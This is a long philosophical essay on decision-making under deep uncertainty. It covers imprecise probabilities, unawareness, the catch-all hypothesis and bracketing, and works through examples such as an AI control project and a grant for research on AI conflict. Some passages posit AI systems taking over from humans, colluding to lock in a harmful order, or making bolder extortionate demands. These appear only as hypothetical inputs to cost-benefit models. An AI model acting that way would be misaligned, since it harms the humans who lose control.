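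Many people feel that a small bonus should not settle a hard choice, but this is weak evidence for ranges. A donor with a precise probability will rarely be at an exact tie, so a small bonus may not change their choice either. If their best guess is 50%, for example, the malaria donation is worth −15, and adding 5 does not change the verdict. The donor may not be able to tell by introspection whether they have a rough best guess or none at all. Insensitivity to sweetening follows from using a range, but the reasons for using one still have to come from the evidence and the arbitrariness of picking a single probability.

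### The case for a single number

Soares and Bergman, two of the critics DiGiovanni answers, point out that people have to act. The funder will either sign the grant agreement or not, and Soares concludes that the funder has to turn uncertainty into a decision as well as possible. DiGiovanni replies that a forced choice does not show that impartial concern for consequences favours the chosen option, since the funder may have signed only to keep a promise. This reply seems right, because having to choose by a deadline does not give the funder an impartial, consequence-based reason for either option.

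A more practical objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Lewis and Shulman, is that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions. He replies that this is circular, because a standard for "better" decisions must either be expected value itself or assume a precise distribution over decision problems. His reply overlooks cases where the results are observable. If many funders estimated how often AI agents would escalate billing disputes next year, anyone could count the errors and see which method did best. The assumption he objects to is needed when someone extends that record to research whose main effects may lie centuries ahead.

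Lewis thinks the extension is reasonable because judging far-reaching effects is similar to making hard geopolitical forecasts, so guesses about those effects should also beat chance. DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record as weak evidence for this. But he also thinks intuitions about distant effects may track something other than the truth, such as which hypotheses occur to people, and he sees no non-arbitrary way to weigh that risk against the evidence. The practical argument therefore holds for many of the testing grant's effects but is inconclusive for the research grant.

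Using a range can also lead people to pass up a guaranteed profit. Elga argues that perfectly rational agents always have sharp probabilities, using a variant of the Dutch book argument, which faults a person's beliefs because they would lead to a bad series of bets. In an invented example, a funder is offered two bets. The first pays 12 if the research helps and costs 10 if it backfires, and the second has the same terms reversed, so taking both guarantees a profit of 2. As the probability that the research helps rises from 45% to 60%, the expected value of the first bet rises from −0.1 to 3.2 and that of the second falls from 2.1 to −1.2. Each bet is better than refusing at some probabilities in the range and worse at others, so maximality permits the funder to refuse one bet and then the other. With any single probability, at least one of the bets would have a positive expected value.

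However, maximality permits this mistake but doesn't require it. A funder who knows that both bets are coming can plan to take both. Defenders of ranges give a similar answer to money pumps, in which a series of trades leaves someone worse off for certain. Thorstad and Mogensen object more broadly that rules built on imprecise probabilities permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that a description of someone's beliefs can be accurate even if the choice rule based on it is disappointing. This is a fair defence of the range as a description, but a range still gives a funder less advice than a single probability would.

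Greenblatt, another critic, grants that humans are not ideal reasoners with a probability for everything, but thinks that maximizing a precise expected value can still be the right standard for them. DiGiovanni answers that a standard has to apply to people in their actual situation, and he doubts that even an ideal reasoner must be precise. If Greenblatt is right about the ideal, the funder still does not know which number the ideal reasoner would assign to the research grant. The ideal helps only if people can estimate what that reasoner would conclude. Averaging over the candidate numbers would require weights, which raises the earlier problem of how to choose them.

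Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who argue for giving priority to the long-term future, claim that no plausible degree of imprecision in the probabilities defeats the case for work on AI risk. Whether this is true depends less on how wide the range of estimates is than on whether it includes net harm. Suppose a project has between 2 and 6 chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe, and at most 1 chance in a million of causing an equally bad one. The chance of preventing a catastrophe varies threefold, but the project is better than doing nothing on every distribution. If the chance of causing one could plausibly be as high as 4 in a million, some distributions count against the project.

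Greaves and MacAskill therefore need grounds for excluding the pessimistic distributions, and DiGiovanni thinks nobody has such grounds once all consequences count. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is also about AI risk work in general, so it does not automatically apply to every project. For the research grant, better commitment devices could help extortionists, and a safety net could encourage AI systems to make bolder demands. These are specific reasons to keep some pessimistic distributions in the set, so the claim looks weaker for this grant than for a project without such obvious ways to backfire.

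### The deference argument

A more abstract objection tries to show that no two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. It grew out of a puzzle that Caspar Hare published in 2010. In a version with the funder's options, a fair coin decides what happens:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Research grant | Doing nothing |
| Sweetened gamble | Doing nothing, plus a sure benefit of 1 | Research grant, plus a sure benefit of 1 |

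The argument then runs as follows:

1. The funder cannot compare the research grant with doing nothing, and adding 1 to either does not help.
2. Whichever way the coin lands, the funder will therefore have no preference for the result of the sweetened gamble over that of the plain one.
3. People may defer to the preferences they know they will have when they are better informed. So the funder may decline to prefer the sweetened gamble now.
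4. But the sweetened gamble offers the same two options with the same chances, each with an extra benefit. So the funder must prefer it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

According to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Hare himself cautiously sided with choosing the option with the best prospects instead of drawing this conclusion. Here, that means keeping step 4 and giving up step 3.

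Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also reject step 3. Suppose one gamble pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails. You know you will prefer one of them once the coin has landed, but you should be indifferent now. Restricting deference to preferences that would decide what to do does not help. If a correct call on a coin wins 10 and a wrong call loses 20, you know your informed self would rather have made one of the bets than none. You should still refuse both, because each loses 5 on average. Deference is clearly sound when you know which option your informed self will prefer, but Francis and Gustafsson see no good reason to extend it to the mere absence of a preference.

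The funder's range leads to the same conclusion. At 45%, the plain gamble is worth −5 and the sweetened one −4, and at 60% they are worth 10 and 11. The sweetened gamble is better by 1 on every distribution, so someone who compares options one distribution at a time accepts step 4 and has to reject step 3.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), later revised as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, reaches a similar contradiction without appealing to a future self. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable. In Lottery 1, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In Lottery 2, both become slightly better-off artists on heads, and both become bankers on tails.

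The argument relies on two principles. Negative Dominance holds that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. If the two lives are incomparable, no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so Lottery 2 is not better. Personal Good holds, roughly, that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones. By this principle Lottery 2 is better, because it gives each person the same chances of being a banker or an artist, but a better life as an artist. Both principles can therefore be true only if the two lives are comparable.

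Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparability should give up Negative Dominance, especially if they regard incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Two invented rankings show why. One values an artist's life at 10 and a banker's at 0, the other reverses these values, and the improvement adds 1 to the value of an artist's life.

| Ranking | Lottery 1, heads or tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails | Lottery 2, average |
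|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist 10, banker 0 | 10 | 22 | 0 | 11 |
| Artist 0, banker 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 11 |

Each outcome of Lottery 2 is better than Lottery 1 on one ranking and worse on the other, so neither outcome is determinately better. But Lottery 2's average is higher on both rankings, so the lottery as a whole is better. Francis and Gustafsson give a more familiar counterexample. You could prefer a job with $160,000 and 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The first job offers more money and more holiday than the gamble does on average, even if you can't rank it against either of the gamble's two packages.

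Someone who represents beliefs as a set of distributions therefore has a principled reason to reject Negative Dominance. The drawback, as Tarsney and colleagues point out, is that several prominent defenders of incomparability also accept deference and would have to abandon it.

DiGiovanni's own reply is that such principles don't show which option has better expected consequences, or why. If the argument succeeded, the funder would know that some ranking was correct but would have no more reason to choose 52% than 49%. That is true, but a contradiction among plausible principles would still be a reason to revise one of them. Rejecting Negative Dominance is the better answer because it removes the contradiction.

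Deferring to someone who knows more about the consequences is a different case. The competition essay *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* accepts DiGiovanni's reply to Hare and to Tarsney and colleagues, but gives the hypothetical case of a researcher who has studied evidence that the funder cannot inspect and who reports that one option is better. The report can be a reason to prefer that option, just as a doctor's advice is for a patient who has not read the medical literature. This seems correct, and it means that the funder's range can narrow without the funder understanding why. But the funder would need reason to think that the researcher could assess the total consequences, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can do that at present.

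### Setting the range

Before debating the ends of a range, a funder should work out the threshold probability at which the decision changes. In the crude research grant, that threshold is 50%. If backfiring were worth −300 instead of −100, it would be 75%, since 0.75 × 100 = 0.25 × 300. A range of 55% to 70% favours the grant in the first case and counts against it in the second. Raising the top of the range to 72% would change neither result, so the funder can concentrate on whether the threshold is defensible.

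The funder can use comparisons with coins or dice to set rough outer limits, then move each end inwards as long as the evidence gives a reason to exclude the numbers beyond it. Asking a colleague to defend an excluded number is a useful test. The ends will still be somewhat arbitrary, because "defensible" is a vague standard, but a rough range commits the funder to less than a precise number inside it would.

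Estimates with several parts need more care. Suppose the benefit of the research is the product of the chance that developers use it, the chance that it still affects later systems and the harm it would then prevent. If the highest defensible value of each is twice the lowest, and the three can vary independently, the highest defensible product is eight times the lowest. Funders who put a narrow range directly on the product may be more confident than their estimates of the parts justify.

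The funder's range of 45% to 60% for the research grant differs from a confidence interval. If a coin lands heads 830 times in 1,000 tosses, a 95% confidence interval for its bias runs from about 81% to 85%. If statisticians repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the coin's true bias. The funder's range has no such guarantee. It does not mean that further thought would probably lead the funder to a number within it, and the middle of the range is no more likely than the ends. Taking the midpoint or trimming the extremes would reintroduce the weights that the funder could not justify.

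A range is probably too narrow if ordinary new arguments keep widening it. Suppose the funder settles on 52% to 60%, then realizes that publishing the research could help people who make threats, which makes 45% defensible as well. The old lower end depended on which arguments the funder had considered, and the new one may too. DiGiovanni points out that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed the apparent value of their projects. A range may also be too narrow if it stops just short of the point where the decision changes, only because the funder's best guess lies nearby. Even a careful range for the listed possibilities has to allow for the catch-all, which covers those nobody has listed.

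Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against using the whole range from 0% to 100% whenever evidence is missing, partly because such a wide range can make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose the testing grant pays for a trial of a new training method, and a good result is nine times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. After a good result, a funder who began with a range of 10% to 90% can raise it to between 50% and about 99%. A funder who began with 0% to 100% still has 0% to 100%, because a starting probability of zero stays at zero and a probability just above zero can remain very small.

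Ngo, another critic, worries that the case for ranges would leave people unable to make everyday decisions, since they never have complete models of those either. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison becomes indeterminate only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a coarse picture. Comparisons of local effects often don't depend on such choices, because people understand what produces those effects and have succeeded many times in similar situations. So the funder can test a method for setting ranges by applying it to the testing grant's effect on this year's billing disputes. If engineers understand how the training works and earlier rounds reduced escalation, ranges that leave it unclear whether another round would help are too wide.

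The test has to be limited to local effects because DiGiovanni thinks people are probably clueless at present about which of any two acts is better when every consequence counts. He would not take an indeterminate verdict on the testing grant's total effects as a sign that the range was too wide.

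## Allowing for possibilities nobody has thought of

The funder's range for the research grant covers only effects that somebody has listed, and any list is incomplete. If the missing effects could change which option is better, the funder has to represent them somehow, without being able to describe them.

### The catch-all

Probability theory requires a list of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the funder thinks that two powerful AI systems have a 30% chance of fighting and a 50% chance of reaching a settlement. The remaining 20% goes to the catch-all, a hypothesis that covers every possibility not on the list. The funder then realizes that the two systems might merge into one. If the funder gives this possibility 10%, the catch-all drops to 10%.

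The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study how beliefs should change when a list grows in this way. A simple rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, so fighting and settlement stay at 3 to 5. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general rule because a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. If a merger is possible, each system may have less to gain from fighting, and the funder could reasonably move to 20% for fighting and 60% for settlement.

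They defend a different principle, roughly that today's probabilities should match the average of those you expect to have once your awareness has grown. A funder who expects next year's list to look worse for the grant should already be more pessimistic about it. But the principle gives little help to a funder who can't say what to expect from that list.

Some philosophers distrust the catch-all because nobody can say what it contains. Chloé de Canson defends it, arguing that someone who thinks of a new possibility is dividing up one they already had, as the funder did by separating the merger from "something else". Ordinary probability theory can then describe growing awareness without special rules.

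But a decision requires a value for the catch-all as well as a probability. A bookmaker who gives a 5% chance to "any other candidate wins" knows what the bet will pay. The funder doesn't know whether the unlisted futures are better or worse than the listed ones. Greaves and MacAskill think this is no deeper a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since people lack information in both cases and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni, citing Joe Roussos, replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off.

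### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

DiGiovanni therefore replaces expected value with unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV), the set of expected values an act has under all plausible ways of filling in coarse or missing possibilities. A funder would calculate it in four steps:

1. List hypotheses about how the future could go, make sure they don't overlap, and add the catch-all.
2. Fill in each hypothesis in several more specific ways, which DiGiovanni calls fine-grainings. "Misaligned AI takes over" might become "it turns everything it can reach into paperclips" or "it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe".
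3. Give each fine-graining a precise value. Then collect the defensible probability distributions over all the fine-grainings, given each act the funder could choose.
4. Calculate the expected value of each act on every distribution.

The UEV of an act a is the set {E_p(V | a) : p in P}, where V is the value of the resulting world and P is the set of distributions. One act is better than another only if its expected value is higher for every p in P. This extends maximality's comparison to distributions over fine-grainings.

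For example, suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the one that leaves humans 1% is worth 10. DiGiovanni imagines one distribution that gives these futures weights of 80% and 20%, and another that reverses the weights. The takeover is then worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 on the first distribution and 8 on the second. Someone could be certain that misaligned AI will take over and still have only a range for how good or bad that would be.

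The fine-grainings still leave out detail. For example, "It leaves humans 1%" doesn't specify who governs those humans or what the AI does with the other 99%. DiGiovanni admits that the precise values are arbitrary and defends the model only as the least bad way to formalize a vague state of mind. A funder who thinks of only three similar scenarios will get a narrow range of values, so the scenarios should differ in ways that greatly affect the value.

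### DiGiovanni's AI safety case

DiGiovanni applies the model to work on AI control. He assumes civilization may soon settle into one of a few attractor states, meaning long-lasting futures that are hard to leave. The work matters because it changes how likely each state is. In the first three, a civilization from Earth makes one set of values permanent and starts to colonize space. Those values belong to AI systems that have disempowered humans in the first state, to relatively benevolent humans in the second, and to relatively malevolent humans in the third. The fourth is the catch-all, which includes extinction before anyone colonizes space.

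The table gives his ranges, with changes in probability in percentage points.

| Future | Change in probability due to the work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up and sees no reason to choose more precise ones. Some of the ranges overlap for reasons he can describe. Humans might be unusually stubborn about philosophy, which could make their future worth less than one run by AI systems. If nobody from Earth colonises space, alien civilisations might do so instead, with better or worse results.

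He then compares three pairs of assumptions, all within the ranges:

| Question | Favourable answer | Net effect | Unfavourable answer | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good is a benevolent human future, if a rogue AI future is worth 0.7? | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Does the work make a rogue AI future less likely? | Yes, by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | No, more likely by 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
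| If a rogue AI future becomes 0.2 points less likely, what replaces it? | Benevolent humans | +0.0010 | Mostly other futures | −0.0003 |

In the first pair, the work makes a rogue AI future 2 percentage points less likely. Of this, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.9 to other futures worth 0, and 0.1 to malevolent humans, whose future is worth −0.2. With the favourable answer, the total is −0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0058. The work breaks even only if the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one.

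The second pair is a failure of implementation robustness. The rogue AI future is worth 0 in both rows, and the loss arises because its extra probability comes from other futures worth 0.5. In the third pair, the work makes a rogue AI future less likely, as intended, but still does harm because most of that probability goes to other futures worth −0.2.

Some combinations within the ranges favour AI control and others count against it, so DiGiovanni concludes that the comparison with doing nothing is indeterminate. This follows from the ranges, but they are invented, so they are not evidence that our real evidence is this weak. They do help locate the disagreement. Someone who thinks AI control is clearly worthwhile would need grounds for excluding the unfavourable answers to all three questions. Good evidence that AI control prevents rogue AI takeovers would settle only the second.

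### The research grant

The same procedure works for the research grant, here with a more detailed model than the earlier one. All the numbers are illustrative. AI conflict is worth −100. The grant might prevent it, but might also help AI systems collude and lock in a harmful order. "Harmful order" could mean anything from a corrupt but bearable regime to permanent oppression, so its value ranges from −20 to −150. Every other listed future is worth 0.

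The grant changes the probability of conflict by between −0.02, a fall of two percentage points, and +0.005. It changes the probability of a harmful order by between −0.001 and +0.01. Its value compared with doing nothing therefore has these limits:

- **Best case:** (−0.02 × −100) + (−0.001 × −150) = 2 + 0.15 = 2.15.
- **Worst case:** (0.005 × −100) + (0.01 × −150) = −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0.

The comparison is already indeterminate without a catch-all, and more precise probabilities might not change that. Even if the funder knew that the grant would make conflict exactly one point less likely and a harmful order exactly one point more likely, the grant's value would still range from −0.5 to 0.8, because the value of the harmful order is so uncertain.

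The worst case combines two failures that may not occur together. Research that makes AI systems better at cooperating should prevent more conflict but also enable more collusion, and research that nobody uses should do neither. If the two move together, so that the change in the probability of conflict goes from +0.005 to −0.02 as the change for collusion goes from −0.001 to +0.01, the range narrows to between −0.48 and 1.8. DiGiovanni lets the values of his attractor states vary independently to keep his model simple. A funder should check this assumption because it can make a project look more uncertain than it is, although here the verdict would be the same.

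Now suppose new evidence shows that the research is more effective than the funder thought, and reduces the probability of conflict by between 0.016 and 0.024. If the two probabilities can again vary independently, the results are:

| Assumptions | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | −2.0 | 2.15 |
| Better evidence on conflict | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| Better evidence, with the catch-all | −0.9 | 3.55 |

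With the better evidence, the grant is clearly better than doing nothing if the funder counts only the listed futures. The last row adds a catch-all for unlisted futures that contributes between −1 and +1, and the grant is then no longer clearly better. A contribution of −1 is not extreme, because the grant would only have to raise the probability of unlisted futures as bad as AI conflict by one percentage point.

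However important the unlisted futures are, the catch-all affects the comparison only if the grant changes how likely or how good they are. To preserve the verdict, the funder would need a reason to think that the grant's unlisted effects subtract less than 0.1.

DiGiovanni makes the general point that an act can also stop being clearly good because it prevents someone else from doing something that was not clearly good itself. Suppose the grant is worth between 0.1 and 2.55, but the researcher it hires would otherwise have worked on a project worth between −3 and 3. On a distribution where the project is worth 3, the funder gives up 3 to gain at most 2.55, so the grant is no longer clearly better than making no grant.

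### Could an exhaustive list replace the catch-all?

The funder could try to avoid a catch-all by defining categories that together cover every possible future, such as "humans keep control of AI" and "humans do not keep control of AI". The funder could then make these categories more specific by asking further questions, such as whether several AI systems compete and whether they can verify one another's commitments.

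DiGiovanni replies that the same problem remains within each category. Ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, more than anyone could assess carefully, and each still covers futures that nobody has imagined. His example is advocacy for digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences. Even if we knew that it is hard to tell which systems are sentient, that most people want to control AI heavily by default, and that misaligned systems cooperate more with people who treat them well, we still couldn't say whether the advocacy does more good by preventing mistreatment than harm by weakening human control.

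A finer list may still be worthwhile. In the grant calculation, dividing "harmful order" into mild and severe versions could show that the grant mainly makes the mild version more likely. If the harm were never worse than −50, the grant's minimum value under the better evidence on conflict would be 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 instead of 0.1, which would stay positive even with a catch-all of −1. Refining the list fails only if the remaining coarseness could still change the answer.

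### Do unknown effects cancel out?

If the funder has no idea what the catch-all contains, it may seem reasonable to assume that its good and bad effects cancel. MacAskill takes this view of how actions affect who is born over the coming thousands of years. Soares says something similar about black swans (rare events that nobody expects). When he has no reason to think they make an outcome more or less likely, he may become less certain of his estimate, but he doesn't raise or lower it.

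DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered consideration is evidence about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. In an invented example, the funder thinks the catch-all is equally likely to be mostly harmful, which would subtract 3 from the grant's value, or mostly beneficial, which would add 3, so it contributes 0. A colleague then points out a harm that nobody had listed.

This discovery may be twice as likely if the catch-all is mostly harmful, because there are more harms to find. The probability that the catch-all is mostly harmful then rises to two thirds, and its contribution falls to −1. But perhaps the worst collections of harms are also the best hidden, which would make an easy discovery twice as likely if the catch-all is mostly beneficial. The contribution would then rise to +1. The funder can keep it at 0 only by assuming that the discovery was exactly as likely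 either way. If both explanations are defensible, the contribution ranges from −1 to +1, even though the funder began with symmetry.

Robi Rahman, a critic, argues that if discoveries tell us which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replies that the information points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear. Rahman is right that a discovery is a reason to revise an estimate. His proposal works if the funder can defend one ratio of likelihoods over the others, but the funder in the example cannot.

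A more probing challenge appears in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question session. Robert Jones, posting for the AI model Claude, asked about an example from James Joyce. An urn contains coins with one grey side and one black side, and for every coin biased towards grey, there is another equally biased towards black. If you draw a coin without knowing its bias, the probability that it lands grey should be exactly 50%, because each coin with a 70% chance of landing grey is matched by one with a 30% chance. Jones asked why the catch-all shouldn't be treated in the same way.

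DiGiovanni agrees about the urn, but argues that we know its contents are symmetrical, whereas we don't know that the effects of a grant are. He adds that we can have reason to think a set of possibilities is asymmetrical even if we can't name any two that differ. For example, a voter may suspect that a poll is skewed without knowing any of the people it missed.

Jones accepted this point and asked whether such general suspicions limit how much the catch-all could add or subtract. If it could contribute only between −0.05 and +0.05, the grant with the better evidence would still be worth at least 0.05. DiGiovanni has a good reason to reject exact cancellation, but suspending judgment also requires the possible imbalance to be larger than the grant's advantage on the listed possibilities. The argument against symmetry doesn't show how large the imbalance could be.

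### Is our sample of possibilities biased?

The funder could also extrapolate from the list. If most of the known considerations favour the grant, perhaps most of the unknown ones do too. This would be reasonable if the known considerations were a random sample of all the considerations.

DiGiovanni describes several reasons to doubt that they are. People who like to act may think more readily of ways action could help, while fear of risk makes potential harms easier to notice. What people think of also depends on their interests and what they happen to read. In a small research community, the founders' concerns and a few influential arguments can shape what everyone else considers. Nobody can collect information about distant parts of the universe, which may also matter to an impartial altruist.

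Suppose a funder has listed ten equally important considerations, of which seven favour the grant. The table shows the estimated share of all considerations, listed or not, that favour it, under different assumptions about how the funder found the ten.

| How the funder finds considerations | Estimated share in favour |
|---|---|
| Both kinds are equally easy to find | 70% |
| Favourable ones are twice as easy to find | 54% |
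| Favourable ones are three times as easy to find | 44% |
| Unfavourable ones are twice as easy to find | 82% |

In the third row, the seven favourable considerations count as only a third of that number, so the ratio is 7/3 to 3 and they are no longer the majority. A funder may suspect several of these biases without knowing which is strongest. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction of the overall bias doesn't justify treating it as zero. A funder can reduce some of the bias by paying critics to look for harms and supporters to look for benefits, but neither group will find possibilities that nobody can currently conceive of.

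Biased samples are also common in everyday decisions, but DiGiovanni says the total impact of an act on everyone is unusually sensitive to what we have missed. His evidence includes a history of discoveries that reversed the apparent value of altruistic projects. Ben West questioned that history in the *AMA* and asked for the clearest example.

DiGiovanni gave the example of campaigns against eating beef. These seemed good for animals until people considered that former beef-eaters might switch to chicken or fish, which would harm many more animals because each one provides so little meat. West replied that he had known about this since his early days in the movement, and that someone had written about it in 2007. He said much the same about attention hazards, the danger that warnings about a technology will attract people who want to build it. Nick Bostrom coined that term in 2011. In West's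 view, people had misjudged known risks rather than been unaware of them.

West also thinks major new considerations have become rarer. The conference discussions he hears are mostly more precise versions of those from 2016. DiGiovanni answers that people knew about the earlier risks only in outline and underestimated them because they hadn't grasped the specific ways things could go wrong. This is plausible, but if every underestimated risk counts as coarse awareness, the historical evidence no longer distinguishes unawareness from ordinary misjudgment, which a funder could correct with better estimates.

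Another participant proposed looking further back, since this research community is young. Chinese alchemists seeking eternal life developed gunpowder and could hardly have imagined modern warfare, which makes this a much clearer case of unawareness. Greaves and MacAskill give a similar example in which medieval altruists might have spread Christianity by force because they couldn't foresee the benefits of science. West finds such cases less compelling than they first appear, because research on historical persistence generally finds weaker long-term effects than one might expect. The gunpowder example shows that radical surprises happen, but the funder can't use it to estimate how often a carefully examined project leads to one.

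### Are intuitions better than chance?

Perhaps the funder doesn't need to model the catch-all. An experienced grantmaker may feel that the research grant is good on balance, and that feeling may already reflect considerations the grantmaker cannot state. Lewis's argument from forecasting supports this, since forecasters do better than chance on hard questions without listing every possibility.

DiGiovanni interprets "better than chance" as a positive correlation between our intuitions and what we would prefer if we could add up all the consequences. But even a positive correlation might not be enough to justify following those intuitions. Suppose a grantmaker is right about 60% of the projects they fund, and that good projects are worth 1 each and bad ones −2. Following the intuition yields 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 per project. The grantmaker would need to know that the mistakes are no worse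 than the successes are good, and a record of forecasting events in the next few years doesn't show that for the far future.

An intuition is also only one piece of evidence. Suppose the funder adds a bonus of 0.2 to every distribution for the grantmaker's approval. The final range in the grant calculation, −0.9 to 3.55, becomes −0.7 to 3.75, which is still indeterminate. A bonus above 0.9 would make the whole range positive, but the funder would have to justify that much trust. A further intuition about how much to trust the first one doesn't help because, as DiGiovanni points out, the funder would have to weigh that intuition too.

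In a different objection, Chappell and Mogensen suggest that some acts are obviously better than others, and that this is a reason to reject any philosophical argument that denies it. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive which act has better total consequences, so such a judgment is justified only if the beliefs about consequences behind it are. Those beliefs concern an extremely complex set of events. The reply is persuasive for the research grant, whose overall value is not obvious to anyone who has considered how it could backfire, but less so for acts whose effects are simple and extreme.

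### How coarse is too coarse?

In his answer to Ngo, DiGiovanni distinguishes ordinary ignorance from too coarse an understanding by whether a comparison depends on arbitrary ways of filling in the details. Buhler (2026) asks where that dependence starts in a short story, *The Train to Arbitraryland*. A train passes through a series of increasingly hard choices, until its passengers no longer have better reasons for their preferences than for the opposite ones.

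The first choice is whether to press a button that would certainly make humanity vanish. Assuming extinction would be bad, the answer is clearly no. The second is whether to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. The AI would probably succeed, but if it failed, the survivors might become more careful and so less likely to go extinct later. Buhler compares stopping it to preventing forest fires, which can leave more fuel for a bigger one. In this second case, the effect on later extinction risk seems negligible.

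It grows as the attackers become weaker and humanity's survival more likely. In later choices, the enemy is a coalition of bioengineers, then the leaders of all nuclear states, then a single president. The first realistic choice may be whether to try persuading the US government to take extinction risks from nuclear weapons more seriously. Doing so could distract the government from greater dangers or make it more willing to retaliate. One passenger leaves the train well before that stop but can't say exactly which choice was the turning point.

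Buhler uses the story to separate two claims. Unconditional cluelessness is the claim that nobody could ever be justified in thinking one act better than another, considering all consequences. The first button seems to refute this claim. Expansive cluelessness concerns nearly all the choices that people face today, and the button has no bearing on it. One reader objected that the button example is easy to judge because it states its long-run consequences in advance. Buhler replied with the second choice, where the outcome is uncertain but preventing the attack still seems justified. The reader thought this case was less clear, since it works only if we already have some grasp of the long-run expected value.

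The missing border is not by itself a decisive objection. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain is not a heap and a million grains can be. DiGiovanni has to show that every real choice falls on the side of the border where acts can't be compared. He considers this only probable at present, and told one questioner that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos might make some acts comparable.

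In the *AMA*, West asked whether we would still be clueless about building a movement for AI safety if we had a theory of movements that try to shape new technologies, and that theory were as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni suspects we would. Success at predicting the next few years might not carry over to the far future, and a theory that covered the far future directly would have to capture an enormous number of factors. He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a good enough theory, but he is open to the possibility that no theory could solve the problem, for instance because we can never learn some of the relevant facts.

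The grant calculation suggests that how much coarseness is too much depends on the size of the advantage. A catch-all of −1 to +1 could outweigh a minimum advantage of 0.1, but not one of 2. The funder can therefore ask how large the unlisted effects would have to be to reverse a decision, and whether that size is defensible. Choosing a project with higher stakes won't necessarily help, because a project that could affect billions of future lives in one known way could probably affect as many in unknown ways, so the catch-all would grow along with the advantage.

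These replies have not persuaded the people who know the argument best to abandon it. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for critiques drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds. This is only modest evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni wrote it and credits Clifton with some of its key points.

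*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026), one of the shortlisted essays, proposes a limit on the catch-all. It treats unawareness as a result of limited computation, which makes it a bounded term rather than an endless regress. West argues that once this term is under control, the remaining uncertainty is within a model we understand, and precise probabilities suit that much better.

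A funder could try to estimate such a limit from the results of successive searches. Suppose five equally thorough searches for new considerations change the grant's estimated value by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the changes keep halving, all later searches together can change the estimate by at most another 0.05, so a grant that is ahead by at least 0.1 will stay ahead. The weak point is assuming that this pattern will continue. Discoveries may be slowing because few important possibilities remain, as West's experience since 2016 might suggest, or because everyone is searching in the same places.

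## Setting aside the effects one cannot assess

Once the ranges allow for the catch-all, every comparison of total consequences may be indeterminate. In that case, maximality permits the funder to choose any of the three options. Kollin and colleagues propose two bracketing rules that can still recommend one of them. The rules differ in how they identify the effects to set aside.

### The malaria donation and the wish

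Kollin and colleagues start from the donor in the earlier example, who can save a child from malaria or grant a sick child's wish. The wish donation was worth 6 in total. The malaria donation was worth between −60 and 15, because it might raise the chance of global resource depletion from 30% to as much as 80%. Maximality therefore permits either donation.

Many people would still say that the donor should save the child. The donor knows that the malaria donation does more for the two children, but has no idea which donation is better for future generations. It seems odd that not knowing about the future should cancel a clear reason to save a life.

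One way to defend this intuition is to give future welfare less weight. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this ethically indefensible in 1928, and an impartial altruist can't adopt it. Kollin and colleagues add that it wouldn't address cluelessness, because people are sometimes more clueless about an early effect than a later one. Ignoring very unlikely outcomes doesn't help either, since depletion has a substantial chance of happening whatever the donor does.

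### Comparing options for part of the world

Bracketing requires a way to compare two acts by their effects at only some locations of value, such as people or regions of space and time. The total value of an outcome must therefore be divisible among these locations. For any group of locations S, let V_S be the sum of the values at those locations. Then E_p(V_S | a) is the expected value of act a for S under distribution p.

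Act a is better than act b for S if two conditions hold:

- E_p(V_S | a) ≥ E_p(V_S | b) for every p in P.
- E_p(V_S | a) > E_p(V_S | b) for at least one p in P.

If the two acts have the same expected value on every distribution, they are equally good for S. The comparison is determinate for S if one act is better for S or the two are equally good, and indeterminate otherwise.

Kollin and colleagues assume finitely many locations, with a precise value at each. They acknowledge that uncertainty this deep also casts doubt on precise values, but leave that complication out.

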